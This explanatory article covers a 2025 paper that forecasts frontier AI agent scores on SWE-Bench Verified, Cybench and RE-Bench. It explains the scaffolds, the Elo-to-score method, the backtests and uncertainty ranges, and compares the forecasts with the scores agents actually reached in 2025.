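# Govind Pimpale's 2025–2026 forecasts for language-model agents on SWE-Bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench

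## What was predicted, and on which tests

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how well AI agents would score on three tests by January 2026. An agent here is a language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, running inside a program that lets it use tools and work through a task over many steps. The tests are SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix in real software; Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking contests; and RE-Bench, a set of engineering problems from machine-learning research. The low-elicitation forecasts are for agents in a simple program with no special tuning, and the high-elicitation forecasts are for the best publicly reported agents.

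| Test | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

RE-Bench has its own scale, on which scores can go above 1. The authors made no high-elicitation forecast for it because they had no public scores from well-tuned agents. Their data came from METR, which built the test and had told them that it put little effort into tuning. They therefore warned that their forecast of 0.73 might be too low.

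The SWE-Bench Verified figures are 54% and 87% in the paper's abstract and results section, but 55% and 85% in its introduction. The second pair is probably the first rounded to the nearest five.

Pimpale and Højmark did the work through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. Apollo Research (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, posted a summary on 24 February that placed the project in the programme's summer 2024 cohort. Højmark was also at Apollo, as were the two supervisors, Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn. Scheurer had the original idea and drew up the first roadmap. Pimpale and Højmark, who contributed equally, ran all the experiments and analyses. Højmark proposed using Elo, a rating based on people's choices between pairs of models' answers, as the intermediate step in predicting a model's test score from its release date. Pimpale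 and Hobbhahn wrote the paper with help from the other two.

Earlier forecasting work mostly predicted the average score of future models. Pimpale and coauthors wanted to predict the frontier, meaning the score of the best agent at a given date. One capable agent is enough to automate a job, however badly the others do at it, and they expected new risks to come most often from the strongest models. The difference between average and best is large on SWE-Bench Verified, where the 17 models they ran averaged about 14% and the best, OpenAI's o1, solved 34%.

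### Elicitation: one model at 33% and at 62%

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is a surrounding program that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The scaffold includes the prompts, the tools, the limits on each run and the rules for retrying. Elicitation is the work people do on the scaffold to get a higher score from the same model.

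Pimpale and colleagues deliberately kept their own scaffold simple. It gave the model a Bash shell (a window for typing commands to the operating system), a Python shell and a tool for viewing and editing files. They capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If the conversation grew too long for the model to process, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions. They added nothing for Cybench, but for SWE-Bench Verified they added a short prompt listing the obvious steps: find the fault, fix it, write a test that shows it, run the tests and submit.

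In this scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the model solved 62.2%. It was Aide, a coding assistant that the AI Agent Index attributes to the company CodeStory. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab that uses extra computing power on each problem, reached 57.4% with the same model. Anthropic, in *Raising the Bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), reported 49% with a simple prompt and two tools.

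Anthropic's 49% is a little hard to reconcile with Pimpale's low-elicitation forecast, because Anthropic's scaffold was about as simple as his. Pimpale's paper describes its editing tool as similar to Anthropic's. Run length may explain part of the gap. Anthropic let the model continue until it decided it had finished or ran out of context, and some tasks took more than 100 turns. Pimpale's 50-message cap would have cut those runs short. The forecast is therefore probably low partly because of the cap, and not only because the prompts weren't refined.

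According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best public scaffolds typically give the model more freedom to act or more inference compute (computing power spent while the model answers, for example on several attempts at one task). They often also build in knowledge of the test, with separate prompts for isolating the fault, writing tests and retrying. The public SWE-bench leaderboard accepts all of these scaffolds, from simple loops to systems that make many attempts and review them. The high-elicitation forecast therefore follows actual public results, but the scaffold changes from one data point to the next, so some of the apparent progress in models comes from better scaffolds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that, on an easier set of similar tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with the best one.

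### SWE-Bench Verified

Pimpale and his co-authors chose three tests of economically valuable skills where an agent has to act, look at the result and act again, and where a program can check the answer. SWE-Bench Verified was the most popular of the three.

Each SWE-bench task begins with a real complaint about a piece of software, posted as an "issue" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, assembled the original 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The agent gets the text of the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. The human fix changes about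 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code refers to a variable before giving it a value. The agent has to find and repair the function. One hidden test then runs `kernS` on the same expression and checks the result, and others check that the rest of the library still works. The agent solves the task only if all the tests pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

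SWE-Bench Verified exists because hidden tests can be unfair. In one of the original tasks, a user complained that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the complaint. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers per task. The screening removed 68.3% of them, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-Bench Verified. The developers estimated that 196 of these would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

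When the forecasts were made, the top SWE-Bench Verified scores in the forecasters' own scaffold were 34% for o1 and 33% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 21%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) put the best public score at 62% at the end of 2024, up from 55% earlier that December. The low forecast implied a rise of about 20 points in a year from the scaffold's top score, and the high forecast implied a rise of about 25 points from the best public score, to 435 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in early 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

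### Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 tasks that Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took from four professional-level "capture the flag" contests held between 2022 and 2024. The organisers of these contests hide a secret string of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and teams compete to break in and read it. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, taking apart compiled programs and several other skills.

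One of the simpler tasks, MOTP, presents a website that asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in it, while the real flag sits on a running server. One file contains the username and password, both "admin". Another checks the one-time codes too loosely, so it accepts a true-or-false value in place of a number. An agent that notices both can send a login request that passes the check, and the server returns the flag. Submitting the right flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into smaller questions for partial credit, but the main score counts only whole flags, and each flag adds 2.5 percentage points.

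The difficulty rating of each Cybench task is the time the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. Without hints, none solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 tasks (17.5%).

Pimpale and colleagues got a similar result with their own scaffold, where the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 20%. Public results were already much higher. Binksmith and colleagues cite 35% for that version of Claude, and 45% for o1 in a test by the US AI Safety Institute.

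The low forecast of 55% means 22 flags, up from 8 for the authors' best agent, which is a larger relative gain than the low forecast for SWE-Bench Verified. It is 11 points below the high forecast, compared with a gap of 33 points on SWE-Bench Verified. The authors attribute the smaller gap to people having put far less effort into tuning agents for Cybench. That is plausible, although the publicly reported score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 15 points above the one the authors got. If people tuned agents for Cybench as much as they had for SWE-Bench Verified, the best agents would probably beat the high forecast of 66%.

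### RE-Bench

RE-Bench has only seven tasks, but they are much longer. In each one, the agent starts with a working but weak solution to a machine-learning research problem and has to produce a better one. Two tasks involve making code run faster, three involve lowering a model's error, and two involve winning more often in head-to-head comparisons. There is no single right answer. The agent writes code, runs experiments, checks the score and tries again until its time is up.

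Tasks use different raw measures (seconds, error, win rate), so METR puts them on a common scale where the starting solution scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. An agent whose solution is halfway between them scores 0.5, and one that improves on the reference scores more than 1. The overall score is the average across tasks.

METR gave the authors scores for eight models. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.51, followed by o1 at 0.47, and GPT-4o scored 0.36. The authors did not know in detail which scaffolds METR had used, which matters because extra attempts raise the score considerably. Binksmith and colleagues report 0.61 for the same Claude model when it made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task and only the best one counted.

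A score of 1, which Pimpale and colleagues call "the expert baseline", is higher than the typical human expert scored. Binksmith and colleagues and *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, tie the scale to a reference solution, not to the performance of the people who later took the test. METR recruited 61 experts to take it, and they made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives their average score as 0.64. Binksmith and colleagues give a median of 0.66, with 1.22 for an expert at the 90th percentile.

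By METR's numbers, an agent scoring 0.73, the forecast for January 2026, would be slightly better than the typical expert with a full working day, though still far behind the best ones. The paper's wording makes that score sound well short of a human engineer's.

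## How release dates were turned into scores

Pimpale and colleagues made each forecast in two steps. They first predicted the Elo rating of the best chat model available in January 2026 on Chatbot Arena, a public website that rates language models by having people compare their answers. They then predicted what a model with that rating would score as an agent on each test.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, calls it a tie or says that both are bad, and only then sees the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns these votes into one number per model. They assume that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings, and they look for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes.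 (The site at first used the Elo system from chess and later moved to a closely related method, Bradley-Terry. Pimpale and his coauthors keep the older name.)

The standard Elo formula, which comes from chess, converts the gap between two models' ratings into an expected share of the votes. The higher-rated model's expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), which is 50% when the ratings are equal and 64% when they differ by 100 points.

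### Why they used release dates and Elo

The forecasts start from release dates rather than training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Training compute would have been the more natural choice, because models have improved fairly steadily as it has grown, but by 2025 companies no longer published it for most frontier models. The published figures would also have needed correcting, because companies often make models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more data than is efficient.

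Release dates are always public. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that a later date does not inherently make a model better. They use it as a stand-in for the quality of training methods and the amount of compute, both of which have increased over time. They cite an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months. If that growth slowed, a forecast based on dates would be too high.

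Pimpale and his co-authors predicted a model's rating from its release date and its test score from that rating, rather than predicting scores directly from dates. One reason is that this lets them use data from more models. A record-setting model helps to establish how fast ratings rise even if nobody has run it on Cybench, and a weaker model helps to establish how ratings relate to scores. They also find it plausible that a single general ability explains most test results, in which case a good measure of it should predict many tests at once.

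The main alternative to Elo was PC-1, a number that summarises a model's results on a group of standard tests. PC-1 did slightly better than Elo in tests on older data. But computing it requires running every model on all of the standard tests, and it stops rising once models reach the top scores on them. Elo has no such limit, because a better model can still win most of its votes against the previous best. Almost every publicly available frontier model also already had an Elo score.

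### The two formulas

The first step is a straight line:

zᵢ = c·xᵢ + d

Here i stands for a frontier model, xᵢ is its release date as a number, and zᵢ is its Elo. The constant c is the number of Elo points the frontier gains per unit of time, and d sets the height of the line. Ordinary linear regression gives the values of c and d.

They fitted this line to frontier models only. A model counts as frontier if no model with an earlier release date has a higher Elo. For instance, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet came out in early 2024 with an Elo of 1201, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo had 1256, so Claude 3 Sonnet was excluded. The earliest model in the data always qualifies, whatever its Elo.

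The line explains at least 91% of the variation in the frontier models' Elo. The selection rule makes such a close fit somewhat easier to get, because it keeps only models that set or match a record, so the points never fall from left to right.

The second step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

yⱼ = σ(e·zⱼ + f), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Here j stands for any model with both an Elo and a test score, zⱼ is its Elo, and yⱼ is its score as a fraction. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitted number e (not the mathematical constant 2.718) sets how steeply scores rise with Elo, and f shifts the curve left or right. When e·zⱼ + f equals zero, the predicted score is 50%. At a high enough Elo, a straight line would predict a score above 100%, whereas the sigmoid rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then flattens as it nears 100%.

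Pimpale and his co-authors used every model they could for this step, including those well behind the frontier. They expected the best models to follow the same relationship between ability and score as the others.

To make a forecast, they put the future date into the first formula and the resulting Elo into the second.

### The models and their scores

For SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in their own simple scaffold. Using the same scaffold matters for the sigmoid because differences in score then come from the models rather than the programs around them. The 50-message cap may still have distorted the curve somewhat. A strong model that could make good use of 100 messages loses more from the cap than a weak one that gets stuck after ten, so scores would appear to rise more slowly with Elo than they really do.

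Three of the 17 models have no Elo in the paper's table, so they cannot be used to fit a curve that starts from Elo. That leaves 14 models for SWE-Bench Verified and 13 for Cybench, because one of the 14 has no Cybench score. For RE-Bench, the only scores available were METR's, which cover eight models.

The low-elicitation curves use only the paper's own results, while the high-elicitation curves also include the best public results from leaderboards. Taken literally, this means that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears at least twice in the SWE-Bench Verified data, at about 33% with the paper's scaffold and at 62.2% with the best public one. An ordinary fit would pass between the two scores, so the high-elicitation curve may lie below what the best agents of the time could do.

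The paper identifies only one of the public results it added, the 62.2%. Apollo Research's summary mentions that one of the high-elicitation results came from a scaffold running OpenAI's o1, but doesn't give the score. The paper names no public results for Cybench, so it is unclear from the paper which results the 66% forecast is based on. The most likely candidates are the 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 45% for o1, both public by the end of 2024, but this is a guess. The omission matters because there were so few tuned Cybench agents that one or two results could have moved the curve a long way.

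### A worked example

The example below illustrates the calculation with just two models in each step. It uses figures from the paper's table, but the paper's own fit used many more points.

For example, the table lists GPT-4 Turbo as a November 2023 model with an Elo of 1256, and o1 as a December 2024 model with 1335. The rating rose by 79 points in a little over 13 months, or about 71 points a year. Continuing at that rate gives about 1409 in January 2026, just over a year after o1's release. Under the Elo formula, a model with that rating would win about 60% of the votes against o1.

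The second step can be illustrated with Claude 3 Sonnet (Elo 1201, 8.2% on SWE-Bench Verified) and, again, o1 (Elo 1335, 34.2%). The inverse sigmoid of 8.2% is −2.42, and that of 34.2% is −0.65. This is a rise of 1.76 over 134 Elo points, so e is about 0.0131, which gives an f of about −18.2. At an Elo of 1409, e·z + f is about 0.32, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 58%.

Together, the two steps imply that the odds of solving a task (the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks) multiply by about 2.5 every year. The odds rise from roughly 34:66 for o1 to 58:42 in January 2026.

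The published low-elicitation forecast is 54%. On this curve, the difference of four percentage points is about 12 Elo points, or two months of progress.

The match is close partly because of which models were chosen. Replacing o1 with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Elo 1268, score 26.9%) in the second step makes the sigmoid much steeper and raises the forecast for January 2026 to 88%. Fitting the curve to all 14 models avoids depending on any one pair, but 14 points is not many, and most of them lie on the lower part of the curve, while the forecast is for the middle.

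In the same example, moving from the published low-elicitation forecast of 54% to the high-elicitation forecast of 87% would take about 132 Elo points on this curve. At 71 points a year, that puts a well-tuned agent nearly two years ahead of a simple one.

### What the method assumes

The straight line cannot represent a slowdown or a sudden jump. If the frontier gained only 40 Elo points a year after o1, the worked example would give 47% for January 2026, and at 100 points a year it would give 67%. Even a large error in the rate of progress therefore changes the low forecast by only about ten percentage points in one year, though the error would grow in later years.

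The assumption that the link from Elo to score stays fixed is harder to believe. Elo measures how much people like a model's answers in conversation, while the tests measure whether an agent can finish a long technical task. In the paper's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini has an Elo of 1274 and solved 7.8% of SWE-Bench Verified, while the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower Elo, 1268, but solved 26.9%. The curve in the worked example predicts 19% and 18%, respectively.

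This is partly because voters reward presentation. When LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, recalculated the ratings to remove the effect of answer length and of formatting such as headings, bold text and lists, GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also reports that some companies tested models privately on the site and published only selected scores, and that some had access to much more of the site's data than others, which made it easier to tune a model to the site's voters.

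If companies get better at pleasing voters without making more capable agents, Elo rises faster than ability and the forecast is too high. The forecast is too low if they train models specifically to use tools and work through long tasks, since an agent will then score higher than its Elo suggests. The second problem seems more important for 2025, because companies had strong commercial reasons to build better coding agents and a chat rating captures only part of that improvement.

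The method also keeps tuning fixed at its early-2025 level. The low-elicitation forecasts on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench mostly do this by definition, because they predict what a future model would score in the paper's scaffold. A better scaffold elsewhere would not prove them wrong, though it could make them less useful. The high-elicitation forecasts predict the scores of the best public agents, so they would be too low if new techniques raised the score of a given model. They probably already include some scaffold improvement, because newer models tended to run in newer scaffolds.

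The sigmoid needs a ceiling, which was set in advance. For SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench it is 100%, meaning that a good enough agent could solve every task. Faulty tests of the kind OpenAI later described would lower the real ceiling. A ceiling of 90% would change the low forecast in the worked example only from 58% to 56%, but it would matter much more for the high forecast of 87%, which would then be almost at the ceiling.

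RE-Bench has no natural maximum, because an agent can always beat the reference solution by a bit more. The forecasts use a ceiling of 1.67, the average of the test creators' estimates of the best achievable score on each task. The second formula becomes 1.67 × σ(e·z + f), which is steepest at a score of about 0.84, so the forecast of 0.73 falls where progress is still speeding up. With a ceiling of 1, the best model METR had tested, at 0.51, would already have been past the steepest point, and the formula could never have predicted a model reaching the expert baseline.

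### What a future Elo means

The 1409 in the worked example has meaning only relative to other models' ratings. Votes show only which of two models people prefer, so ratings that were all 500 points higher would fit the votes equally well. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site sets the scale by fixing one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measuring all the others from there.

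The choice of 1114 does not affect the forecast. If every rating went up by 500, the line would sit 500 points higher, the fitted value of f would fall by 500 times e, and the predicted test scores would not change. This holds only if both steps use ratings from the same table.

If voting patterns change, the rating gaps between models change too, which is a problem for this method. Evidence from the period the forecast was built on is somewhat reassuring. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters became harder to please, and the share who said that both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, so a rating gap seems to have meant much the same thing at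 the end of that year's data as at the beginning.

The site changed much more in 2025. LMArena found that visitors were asking more coding questions and more difficult questions. In May, a new interface let people continue a conversation after voting, with new models taking over from the winning answer. Counting votes from these continued conversations lowered the ratings of all of Google's Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though the models had not changed.

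The operators also changed the calculation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they tightened the filter that discards most copies of very common questions, which removes about 10% of votes. The same month they improved the weighting that makes up for some models appearing less often than others. In September they started filtering out people with odd voting patterns, and in January 2026 they applied their filters more consistently across all votes.

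Pimpale and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They advise reading any Elo forecast as a future model's rank against the models of early 2025, since the ratings might look quite different by the time it came out. A model rated 1409 on the January 2026 leaderboard might therefore be stronger or weaker than the one in the worked example, which makes the first step hard to check on its own. The forecasts of test scores don't have this problem, because whether an agent solves a task doesn't depend on how other models perform.

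## How sure the authors were: backtests, ranges and warnings

Before forecasting any agent scores, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest. They fitted six forecasting methods to older models, used each to predict the scores of newer ones, and compared the predictions with the known scores.

### Six methods on 38 models

The backtest used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table on which the company Hugging Face compares openly downloadable models on six tests. In each test the model reads a question or instruction and writes an answer, so the backtest involved no agents. The tests cover general knowledge (MMLU-PRO), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), multistep reasoning (BBH and MuSR) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The authors used the 38 models that also had an Elo rating, which were released between March 2023 and September 2024.

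The authors sorted the models by release date and cut the list into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. They measured the error only on frontier models and skipped any group that had none.

Each of the six methods starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, and predicts the test score directly, through Elo, or through a summary score called PC-1. PC-1 comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), where it accounts for about 80% of the variation in test results. Ruan and his coauthors used three such scores, which together accounted for about 97%, and got their best predictions that way in most experiments. Pimpale and colleagues used only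 the first. When predicting a test, they left it out of PC-1 so that its results couldn't leak into the prediction.

They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual scores. It gives large misses more weight than a plain average does. For example, a method that misses by 5, 5 and 14 percentage points has an average miss of 8 points but a root-mean-square error of about 9.

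| Route to the test score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.095 is 9.5 percentage points. The best method predicted scores from release date through PC-1. The authors chose the runner-up, which used Elo instead of PC-1, because Elo data were easier to get. The two methods' errors differed by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, since they were measured on a handful of frontier models.

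The 0.197 for compute through Elo is harder to explain. Elo gave the second-best result with dates and the worst with compute, although compute did reasonably well by itself. The small sample may be the whole reason. The two columns also seem to cover slightly different models. The compute methods count a model as frontier if no model trained with less compute outscores it, which can give a different set than selecting by release date.

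The authors separately tested the last step by using the sigmoid to predict test scores from each model's actual Elo, for all models and not just the frontier. The error was 0.080, compared with 0.068 for PC-1, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Even with a future model's exact Elo, then, the predicted score would typically be off by about eight points. Much of the full method's 0.095 error therefore probably comes from the step between Elo and test score. Release date has the largest error here because companies release weak and strong models in the same month.

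### How much the backtest supports

Apollo Research's summary calls the two-step method "competitive", which fits the evidence better than "validated", the word used in the paper's abstract. In the backtest, the method predicted scores on question-answering benchmarks about as well as rival methods did over short periods.

Predicting how models perform as agents from how well they answer questions is a large step, and Elo too is based on written answers. There is some outside support for it from Ruan and his coauthors, who report that scores like PC-1 also predicted agent abilities, and that results from weaker models predicted the abilities of stronger ones. But they used three scores, none of which was Elo.

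*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for more caution with SWE-Bench Verified. The paper combines results from 38 tests into one capability number for each of 179 models. This number predicted scores on most well-covered tests fairly closely, but on SWE-Bench Verified the prediction was too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and his coauthors take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models harder for code. If so, a forecast based on general ability will tend to be too low for the best coding agent, which Pimpale wanted to predict.

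The backtest was also much easier than the real forecast in one respect, because some of its windows were only two months long, while January 2026 was eleven months away when the paper came out. The six methods did not include the simplest one, which is to assume that the best score stays the same. That assumption might do quite well over two months, so it is difficult to tell how much of the accuracy came from the fitted curves.

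Ten days before Apollo's summary, Hugging Face published *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), which described the company's scoring of the mathematics test as broken. Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. The backtest probably used the old scores, since many of its mathematics results are close to zero. The mistake affects one test in six and all six methods, so it may not have changed the methods' ranking. It could have made the forecast errors look smaller, because a score that stays near zero is easy to predict.

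The true uncertainty in the agent forecasts was almost certainly larger than 0.095. That error comes from short-range forecasts of question-answering, while the agent forecasts look further ahead and cover a different kind of task. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-Bench Verified therefore can't be read as 54% give or take 9.5 points.

### Predicted dates and their ranges

To show how uncertain they were, the authors used a bootstrap to estimate a range of dates for when agents would reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% on Cybench and a score of 1 on RE-Bench.

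A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which data points happened to be available. With 14 models, for example, it draws 14 times at random from the list, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the curves to this new list and records the date when they reach the threshold. Pimpale and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range that remains after dropping the earliest 250 and latest 250 dates.

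| Forecast | Threshold | Predicted date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, high elicitation | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, low elicitation | 90% | January 2028 | none in the summary |
| Cybench, high elicitation | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Cybench, low elicitation | 90% | June 2027 | none in the summary |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

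Simple agents trail the best ones by 22 months on SWE-Bench Verified and by six months on Cybench, where people had done less tuning. The RE-Bench interval spans seven years and nine months (Apollo's summary gives it as over eight years), so it barely narrows down the date. That forecast depends on eight scores, the highest of which is 0.51, and the curve has to extend to almost twice that.

All three intervals extend much further after the predicted date than before it. The SWE-Bench Verified interval starts five months before the predicted date and ends 18 months after it. The RE-Bench interval starts 16 months before and ends 77 months after.

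This follows from the arithmetic. Solving the two formulas for the date x at which the score reaches s gives

x = ((σ⁻¹(s) − f)/e − d)/c

where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid. The rate of progress c and the steepness e are both divisors, and dividing by a small number has a bigger effect than dividing by a large one. In the earlier worked example for simple agents, 90% on SWE-Bench Verified requires an Elo of about 1552, which is 217 points above o1. At 71 points a year, the frontier gets there around January 2028, which happens to match the published date. If progress is 30 points a year faster, the date moves forward by about 11 months. If it is 30 points slower, the date moves back by more than two years.

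The early end of the range is also limited. Every resample contains only models that had not yet reached the threshold, so few of the fitted curves can cross it very soon.

### What the ranges leave out

The bootstrap varies the data but uses the same two formulas and the same fixed ceiling in all 10,000 fits. If faulty tasks made it impossible to score above 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, for instance, no agent would ever reach 90%, but every fit would still produce a date for it. Running more fits would smooth the histogram but wouldn't make the interval more trustworthy.

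Intervals of this kind are usually too narrow. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that analysts tend to choose the model that best fits past data and then calculate the uncertainty as if that model were true. In one of his examples, ten economic models used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Uncertainty within a single model made up only about 20% of the total, and the rest came from not knowing which model to use. Chatfield also cites a comparison of three ways to calculate intervals for growth curves, a family that includes S-shaped ones, in which the bootstrapped intervals were "far too narrow".

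A more recent example shows that past data may do little to settle which curve to use. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. METR had fitted an exponential curve to the same data. Both curves fit the 15 leading models reasonably well, but they diverge after that. Ge and his coauthors present their curve to show that such forecasts are fragile, not as a rival prediction. A bootstrap on either curve would produce an interval that doesn't account for the other.

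The dates above are when the fitted curve reaches 90%, but people care about when the first agent does. Individual agents fall above and below the curve, and the first to pass 90% will probably be one that scores above it. For that reason alone, the first crossing is likely to come somewhat earlier than the central date.

Pimpale and colleagues thought the biggest omission was inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs. Nearly all the models behind their forecasts had improved mainly through larger and better training on text. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Companies could then also improve agents through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the kind of multi-step tasks that agents carry out, which also teaches a model to make good use of extra inference compute. The high-elicitation data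 included only one o1 result, too little to establish a new trend. According to Apollo Research's summary, some of the team therefore thought the estimates were too conservative, possibly even the high-elicitation forecasts.

Ho and colleagues later found that a straight-line extension of their own capability trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that starting date to make the line look as bad as possible, and every model that set a new record after it was a reasoning model. Their data also suggest that progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, although their method for detecting such changes also found one in 38% of simulations that had none. Their scale isn't Elo, but the modest error in general capability suggests that the first of Pimpale's two steps was fairly safe. The second step was riskier because of the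 new training on agent tasks.

Better scaffolds would have a similar effect, and the authors expected many improvements were still possible. They also warned that there are, by definition, few frontier models. This is the only weakness the bootstrap captures, at least in part. They also noted that their three benchmarks leave out other agent work, such as browsing the web.

One omission, a slowdown in the growth of training compute, would have delayed the thresholds. But the two that the authors considered most likely, more inference compute and better scaffolds, both make agents improve faster than the curves predict. The early ends of the intervals were therefore less reliable than the late ends, even though the late ends are much further from the central dates.

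## What agents scored in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, the best agents scored somewhat below the high-elicitation forecast on SWE-Bench Verified and well above the forecasts on Cybench and RE-Bench. The table also gives the median predictions from a survey about the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the survey results with the final scores.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
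|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the first two results, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the third. Both models came out in November 2025. On SWE-Bench Verified, 80.9% is about 405 of the 500 tasks, 30 fewer than the forecast.

Gemini 3 Pro's average score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. If it had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but neither had an RE-Bench result.

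AI Digest, an online publication, ran the survey and recruited 421 people through X and its monthly newsletter. About three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecast was far more accurate than the model's on RE-Bench and slightly less accurate on the other two tests. Those with high RE-Bench forecasts tended to argue that companies would train for tasks of this kind and that reasoning models would be good at them. A curve fitted to older models can't account for either factor. Some respondents wrongly expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores on Cybench.

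Respondents also had newer information on SWE-Bench Verified. The survey's reference figures came to include 71.7% for OpenAI's o3, while the best public result Pimpale and colleagues named was 62.2%. Respondents' forecasts were still too high by about as much as the forecasting model's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that the model solved 82% of Cybench challenges on a single attempt, averaged over 39 of the 40. The company left out the other because of problems with infrastructure and time. It also notes that many of its tests of dangerous abilities use whichever version of a model scored highest during training, so the 82% may not be for the exact version it released. Its next system card gives 79% for Opus 4.5, on a slightly smaller set of challenges. Both figures are well above 66%.

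### Simple agents and the forecast of 54%

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was much further off than the high-elicitation one. Its closest test is mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold from the SWE-bench team that gives every model the same prompt and a single tool, a Bash shell. In July 2025, the official SWE-bench site announced that this scaffold had reached 65% with about 100 lines of code, so a simple agent had passed the forecast 54% half a year early.

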